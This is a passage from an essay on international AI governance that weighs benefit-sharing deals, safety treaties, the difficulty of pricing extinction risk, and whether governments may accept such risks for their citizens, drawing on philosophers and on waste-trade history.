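Several proposals would use AI's benefits to secure restraint, but they differ in whose restraint they secure. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a coalition modelled on Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate AI safety at home, share AI's benefits, and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. American companies would be regulated too, but by the United States itself, so Malawi would have to rely on American regulators to restrain them. The benefits are meant to offset the burden of regulation, which is very small for a country with little AI industry.

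Under another proposal, strategic benefit sharing, the US government could trade AI's benefits for concessions from other countries. It might offer rivals specialised defensive AI in return for a promise to stop their most dangerous projects and not to steal American models. Allies such as Taiwan might get money or military protection in return for chips and stricter export controls. These deals would restrain the recipients, and proponents hope they would also give the United States a secure enough lead to slow down and spend more time on safety.

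A developer with a secure lead would lose less by slowing down, but it might still choose not to. In the earlier example with two developers, each lost 30 by slowing down if its rival kept going and 12 if both slowed. Paying the rival to stop might reduce the leader's loss to about 12, but a purely self-interested leader would still go fast unless it were charged more than 12 for doing so or paid more than 12 to slow down. The proposal also mentions sharing power by giving other countries a say over when the United States develops or deploys a system. That could restrain the developer if those countries could block decisions as well as comment on them.

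*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would restrain developers directly, through strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would test the model during development, and if they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Auditors would also check the company's security and management. The rules would ideally cover military projects too, and the treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

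Scholefield and colleagues think benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives for joining this treaty, since states might join for access to technology or markets. But a payment for joining would affect the developer's choice only if the developer state had to follow the safety rules to keep receiving it or to avoid a penalty. Each member would have to enforce a pause on its own territory, so the agreement would again depend on the American and Chinese governments acting against their own companies.

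### Whether risk can be measured well enough to price

Charging for harm requires somebody to estimate it. The estimate can be fairly rough if the only aim is to make the developer choose the slow project. If officials misjudge the harm from both projects by the same factor, the developer still builds the slow one as long as the estimates are between 0.6 and 7 times the true harm. Below that range the charge is too small to change the developer's choice, and above it the developer builds nothing.

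Estimates of extinction risk vary much more than that. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent would charge at least 500 times as much as one that puts it at 0.01 per cent. Officials also have to know which project is safer. If they mistake a fast project for a careful one, the charge rewards the wrong choice.

Tests of AI models can't yet settle the matter. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change its result greatly, and that nobody can think of every way an AI might cause harm. In 2024 the British government's AI safety institute said that its evaluations couldn't certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because it might answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon.

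American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for AI systems escaping human control.

Tying money to test results would probably make the tests less reliable as well. Developers know best how to get a model to show what it can do, and a developer that had to pay more if its model tested as dangerous would have reason not to try hard. Independent testers would need deep access to the model and enough skill to notice when a developer was holding back.

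The alternative is to pay for steps that inspectors can check, such as using less computing power, passing a security audit or halting a training run. Computing power is the easiest of these to monitor because it depends on large numbers of physical chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most practical way to track the chips. They rank satellite images and other remote sensing second, inspections third, and controls inside the chips last for now.

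Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less of it, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Some researchers want to revise the limit every couple of months. Existing proposals for international agreements would begin regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

A developer might also meet the agreed conditions without becoming much safer. Suppose it can pass every check at a cost of 5 while reducing the outsider's harm only from 60 to 50. If the outsider pays 40 for the verified steps, it ends with −90, which is 30 worse than having no deal, and the developer ends with 135. Outsiders should therefore pay only for steps they can both verify and reasonably expect to reduce the risk.

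A complete halt to large training runs may come closest, because a data centre's power use could reveal a violation and a halt leaves little room for token compliance. Checking that a company is doing careful research is much harder, since inspectors would have to judge the work itself. Inspections could also affect the race by revealing each side's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a model in which states compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but may compete harder if they discover they are close.

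## Whether a government can accept extinction risk for its people

Suppose a developer state offers enough money and pays it on time. The government that takes the money would be agreeing to a risk to every citizen's life, and it may have no right to do that. The case for letting it agree starts from things people already do:

1. A person may accept a small risk of death in return for pay, as miners and roofers do, and an employer who pays for the risk does them no wrong.
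2. A government may accept small risks of death for its citizens, as it does when it approves a motorway or a power station.
3. A risk of extinction is a risk of death like these, so a large enough payment can make it acceptable.

If all three claims are true, a government may sell its consent to frontier AI development. The earlier estimates limit the last claim, because under the main assumption about utility no sum makes up for a risk above about 18 per cent. But the price of a 1 per cent risk is finite, so the argument might still work for small risks.

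### Pricing a risk when somebody is sure to die

Economists often judge a public project by a compensation test, which compares the least that the losers would accept with the most that the gainers would pay. If the second amount is larger and the gainers do compensate the losers, nobody ends up worse off.

In *Trying to Value a Life*, the philosopher Broome (1978) points out that no project that kills somebody can pass this test. No sum compensates a person for certain death, because they won't be alive to spend it. A project that relieved the suffering of millions would therefore fail if one worker died building it. Economists had avoided this result by pricing each worker's risk of death instead of the death itself, since nobody knows beforehand which worker will die.

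Broome thinks this takes advantage of people's ignorance. He imagines a government that wants to close the only clinic for a rare and otherwise fatal disease while a laboratory is still processing some tests. Everybody faces a small risk and would accept a small payment, so the closure passes. Once the results arrive, the people who have the disease would refuse any sum. The closure also passes if a computer has put the names in an unopened box, or if officials have read the names and told no one. The method favours a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person. If people ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of death, a government could kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and record no cost.

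Once such a project is over, somebody has died without compensation, so the government can't defend it by saying that nobody lost. Broome doesn't conclude that all such projects are wrong. Some may do enough good to justify a death, but the government has to show this by weighing the good against the deaths, not by adding up the payments people would have accepted beforehand.

Defenders of risk pricing reply that the infinite price comes from how people value money and doesn't make the loss infinite. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, explains that money is worth less to people who are less likely to live to spend it. Someone asked to accept almost certain death would therefore demand an enormous sum, but a small risk barely reduces the value of money. For this reason, Linnerooth considers it legitimate to price small risks in advance, but not large ones.

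*Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) shows that information about who is in danger can reverse the test's result even when nobody faces certain death. Under the compensation figures given earlier, two people who each face a 5 per cent risk want a 31 per cent rise in consumption, or 62 per cent between them. If a doctor finds that one of them faces a 10 per cent risk and the other none, the person at risk wants 100 per cent. A project with gains worth 80 per cent would pass before the diagnosis and fail after it, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

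Linnerooth's reply defends the price of a single 1 per cent risk fairly well, but not the prices of a series of such risks. A developer might buy consent to ten generations of AI, each with a 1 per cent risk, and pay about 5 per cent of consumption each time. The payments would total about 48 per cent of consumption, but compensating people for the combined risk of 9.6 per cent would require 91 per cent.

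### Whether extinction has hidden victims

Broome's objection depends on the government knowing that somebody will die. Extinction is different, because either everybody dies or nobody does. If air pollution gives each of Malawi's 20 million people a one-in-10,000 chance of death, about 2,000 of them will almost certainly die, and they would refuse any payment if they knew who they were. If extinction poses the same risk to each person, the chance that nobody dies is 9,999 in 10,000, so there may be no victims for the government to trick.

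I find no way to rescue the objection in its original form, so it works much better against pollution than against extinction.

 It still applies fully to ordinary AI accidents, such as bad medical advice, which will kill some people and spare the rest.

The clinic examples still apply, because an AI system may already have the flaw that would lead it to kill everybody, just as the names are already in the box. If a few months of testing could find the flaw, a developer that buys consent before testing is profiting from ignorance it could remove. If its staff have seen worrying results and kept quiet, it is acting like the officials who read the names. A government should therefore refuse to name a price until the developer has run the tests and disclosed the results.

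Broome's later *How to value a person's life* (2022) gives a different reason for caution. It argues that, leaving fairness aside, the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability. A 1 per cent risk of extinction would then be at least as bad for Malawians as a policy certain to kill 200,000 of them. At the values used earlier, Malawi's compensation would be about $21 billion, and it is hard to imagine a government openly accepting that sum in exchange for 200,000 deaths.

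The extinction risk seems somewhat fairer than other risks because everybody shares it and nobody dies so that others can benefit. Broome agrees that spreading a risk is fairer than concentrating it on one person. But he warns that his measure may not capture everything bad about extinction, because it sets aside any value the human species has beyond the wellbeing of its members.

### Nozick on paying for risks

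Employers pay workers who have agreed to take a risk. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people may harm or endanger others without their consent, as long as they pay full compensation.

He gives several reasons against such a general rule. People would live in fear of what others might do to them, and those who were frightened but escaped harm would get no compensation. The rule would also give the whole gain to the person who imposes the harm. In the running example, a developer that only has to cover the harm from the fast project pays 60 and keeps 40, whereas one that has to get consent first might pay 80. Finally, no payment can compensate for some harms, above all death.

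Nozick thinks people may ban an activity that is too dangerous, but not every risky activity, since that would outlaw most of ordinary life. They must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage. If they stop an epileptic from driving, for example, they should help with the cost of getting around. Nozick limits this duty to ordinary activities that matter in people's lives. He thinks nobody owes a man compensation for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on other people. A developer state could try to use the principle to demand payment for slowing down, but building an AI system that might kill everybody is closer to Russian roulette than to driving, because almost no state does it and none needs it for ordinary life.

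Nozick's theory also creates a problem for a government that sells its people's consent. He holds that a state has only the powers that individuals could give it, and no one can give away a neighbour's right to be safe. A majority could therefore sell its own consent to the risk, but not the minority's.

### Whom a government can speak for

Most people allow governments more authority than Nozick does. Few think one objector should be able to stop a motorway from being built. But the people a motorway puts at risk can usually use it, vote out the ministers who approved it, or get the next government to make it safer, whereas no one would be left to correct a decision that led to extinction.

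Many governments don't represent their people even on ordinary questions. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024. A dictator could agree to the risk on his country's behalf and keep the payment. Something similar already happens with oil and minerals, which other countries buy from whoever holds power. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, count this "international resource privilege" among the practices behind global poverty. Paying citizens directly would stop the theft, but it wouldn't mean they had agreed to the risk. Elected leaders have a milder version of this problem, because they can spend an advance payment before the next election while the risk lasts for decades.

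Even in a democracy, some citizens would refuse any sum. Governments often override dissenters, but human rights law doesn't let a majority decide everything. If Druzin and colleagues are right that this law obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk, the duty applies to a state that takes money as well as to one that pays it. A government with no leverage over AI development could probably accept payment without breaching the duty, since it would not be giving up any means of protecting its people. A government that sold its control over chip-making machines would have a much weaker case if that control could have slowed a dangerous project.

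Children make up almost a third of the world's population and about half of Malawi's. Parents accept risks on their children's behalf, but they are supposed to do so for the child's benefit, so some of the money would have to reach the child. A scheme designed for adults could easily give children too little. Doubling consumption for 40 years makes up for a 10 per cent risk to somebody with 40 years left to live. A ten-year-old with 60 years left would need her consumption quadrupled for those 40 years, because the payments would stop 20 years before she died.

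Nobody can ask or pay future generations, and philosophers disagree about whether extinction would harm them. On one view, people who never exist lose nothing, so nobody owes them anything. By contrast, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which were peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also end human history. If Parfit is right, a deal that fully compensated everyone alive would still leave most of the loss uncompensated.

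A trust fund for later generations wouldn't solve this, because they could draw on it only if extinction never happened. It makes more sense for a catastrophe such as a lasting dictatorship, because the victims would exist, but the dictatorship would probably control the fund.

### When refusal would not stop the project

A representative government might consider all this and still agree, but its agreement would mean less if the project were going ahead anyway. The outsider with leverage of 15, for example, might settle for 7.5 because it would otherwise face the same harm of 60 and receive no money.

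The government can defend taking the payment, since its citizens are better off by 7.5. But the developer can't treat the government's acceptance as permission to impose the risk, just as a car thief can't treat the owner's acceptance of a tenth of the car's value as a sale.

Whether the offer is coercive depends partly on what the exposed states had a right to beforehand. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick compared a proposal with what would otherwise happen in the normal or morally expected course of events. If exposed states have a right to be free of the risk, the developer is threatening to violate that right without compensation unless they accept 7.5. If they have no such right, it is offering them a bonus. The law on cross-border harm doesn't settle whether they have this right, so the two sides can honestly disagree about whether the payment is a bribe, a gift or an insult.

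A developer that only wants to compensate people has no reason to stop them from objecting afterwards, so a contract that requires silence suggests the developer is paying for more than compensation. A government in a weak position should therefore try to take the money while keeping its right to vote against the project and campaign for restraint.

### The Swiss nuclear-waste survey

Some people who might consent to a risk for nothing refuse when they are offered money. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey of 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that Switzerland was considering in 1993 as a site for a radioactive waste facility. About 51 per cent said they would accept the facility. When interviewers asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament compensated every resident, support fell to about 25 per cent.

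The offers ranged from 2,500 to 7,500 francs per person per year. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) describes the payment as about six weeks' average salary. When interviewers offered more to those who had refused, only one person changed his mind, so the residents were probably not refusing just to get more money.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the fall as "motivation crowding-out", in which payment weakens a person's sense of civic duty. Residents knew the waste had to go somewhere, and many seem to have felt obliged to help until they were offered money. Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger add in *The old lady visits your backyard* (1996) that people were rejecting what they saw as a bribe.

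The effect isn't universal or permanent. Frey and colleagues think a "compensation cycle" may eventually win over a host community, and Wolfenschiessen voted for the facility in 1994, with compensation on offer. Voters in the surrounding canton blocked it in 1995 and 2002. In a randomised choice experiment on nuclear waste, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced free riding and could help overcome local opposition.

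If the Swiss survey's findings apply to AI, a foreign government that offers money might harden voters against a deal, and raising the offer might not win them back. But the survey covered one village and hypothetical payments, and cabinets may think about money differently from householders. The residents also had a civic reason to accept the waste, because it came from their own country. Malawians have no such duty to bear a risk for American or Chinese companies, so a payment may destroy little goodwill, though it could easily look like a bribe.

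### Cheap consent and the export of pollution

If developers pay each country its own minimum compensation, a Malawian will receive far less than a Japanese person for the same risk. In December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that used this kind of reasoning to suggest that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. The memo's reasons were that illness costs less in lost wages where wages are low, that extra pollution does less damage where the air is still clean, and that poor people have more urgent worries than a slightly higher risk of cancer in old age. After the memo leaked and caused an outcry, Summers said the passage was ironic.

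Waste traders had already acted on similar logic. In 1987 and 1988, Italian companies shipped thousands of drums of toxic waste to Koko in Nigeria, where a landowner rented them his yard for about $100 a month. He had little idea what was in the drums, and his neighbours had not agreed to the deal.

The Basel Convention, which took effect in 1992, requires the importing government's written consent to shipments of hazardous waste. Even then, the exporting state must stop a shipment if it has reason to think the importer can't handle the waste safely. Many developing countries thought these rules were too weak, because a poor government might agree to almost any shipment for money. In 1995 the treaty's members adopted an amendment that bans exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones. It took effect in 2019 for the states that had ratified it.

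Many governments decided that they were safer without the power to sell consent to hazardous waste, which is a problem for the claim that a government may accept any risk if the price is right. A defender of trade could reply that the ban also deprives poor countries of income and recycling jobs. But if governments don't trust themselves or one another to sell consent to a toxic dump, they have more reason to distrust such consent when the risk is extinction.

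Lower payments to poorer people are not always unfair. Broome (2024) says that people in poor countries accept less money for a risk because money is worth more to them, and that their lives are no less valuable. A smaller sum can therefore compensate a Malawian as fully as a larger one compensates a Japanese person. Lower payments become unfair when officials treat the smaller sum as a measure of how bad the deaths would be. Broome's *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* argues for adjusting willingness to pay for differences in wealth. The Regulatory Review's *The Long-Term Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) defends willingness to pay because economists use it to value all policy benefits, so abandoning it for deaths would affect how they value every other benefit. Consistency is a fair concern, but it doesn't show that the unadjusted figures are right.

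Because every country shares the risk of extinction, putting a lower price on that risk in poor countries makes a project easier to justify for the whole world. If the risk is 1 per cent, a project worth $100 trillion to its developer would be justified at the $70 trillion price based on local values but not at the $650 trillion price based on American ones, only because most of the people in danger are poor. The lower price may be a reasonable guide to how much to pay them, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to run the risk.

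### Benefits already due to everyone

Developers would probably compensate countries partly with access to AI or a share of its profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone already has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept their obstetric forceps secret for generations, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

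Each of the five arguments has a different weak point. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific progress, but claims based on basic needs end once those needs are met. Developers can do enormous good at a fairly small cost, although some philosophers doubt that morality requires them to. Birthplace shapes people's lives unfairly. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country. Critics may accept that this is unfair without agreeing that AI companies must correct it.

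The other two arguments concern how the world produces technology. AI depends on knowledge built up over centuries and on the work of miners, teachers and many others today, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think all of them deserve some return. It is harder to show that a remote fishing community contributed. Finally, the world economy runs on rules that favour rich countries, and sharing AI's benefits would help to correct this injustice. Together, the arguments support a claim to a share of the benefits, though the share has no fixed size and other considerations can sometimes outweigh the claim. Developers may still earn more than everyone else, but they have no right to keep all the benefits.

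If this is correct, a developer state can't count benefits it already owes other countries as compensation for the risk, just as an employer can't count the wages she owes a worker as danger money. Economic gains cut the earlier bill for a 1 per cent risk from $70 trillion to $19 trillion. If non-developer states had a right to those gains, the bill would go back to $70 trillion.

The best reply is that nobody can claim a share of a technology that doesn't exist, so a country deciding whether it would be better off with AI than without it should count every benefit, including those it could later claim as a right. A worker considering a dangerous job likewise counts the whole wage, even though her employer will owe it to her once she has done the work.

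This reply succeeds if the alternative is no AI at all, but not if the alternative is the slower project, whose benefits the developer would have the same duty to share. In that case, the developer owes extra compensation for the additional risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow for this by listing exposure to risk as a further reason why people might deserve compensation. A contract could state how much of a payment is a share of AI's benefits and how much is compensation for the danger.

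If a country already has a claim to benefits, some offers also look more like threats. Dennis and colleagues describe how a developer state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then relax the restrictions for countries that sign an agreement protecting the developer's lead. Or it could threaten to cut off AI that a country's public services depend on.

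Dennis and colleagues therefore want poorer countries to help design both benefit sharing and the wider rules for AI. They cite a UN count of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN system. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat having a say over AI as separate from receiving a share of its benefits. So a country could receive its full share and still object that nobody had asked it about the danger.
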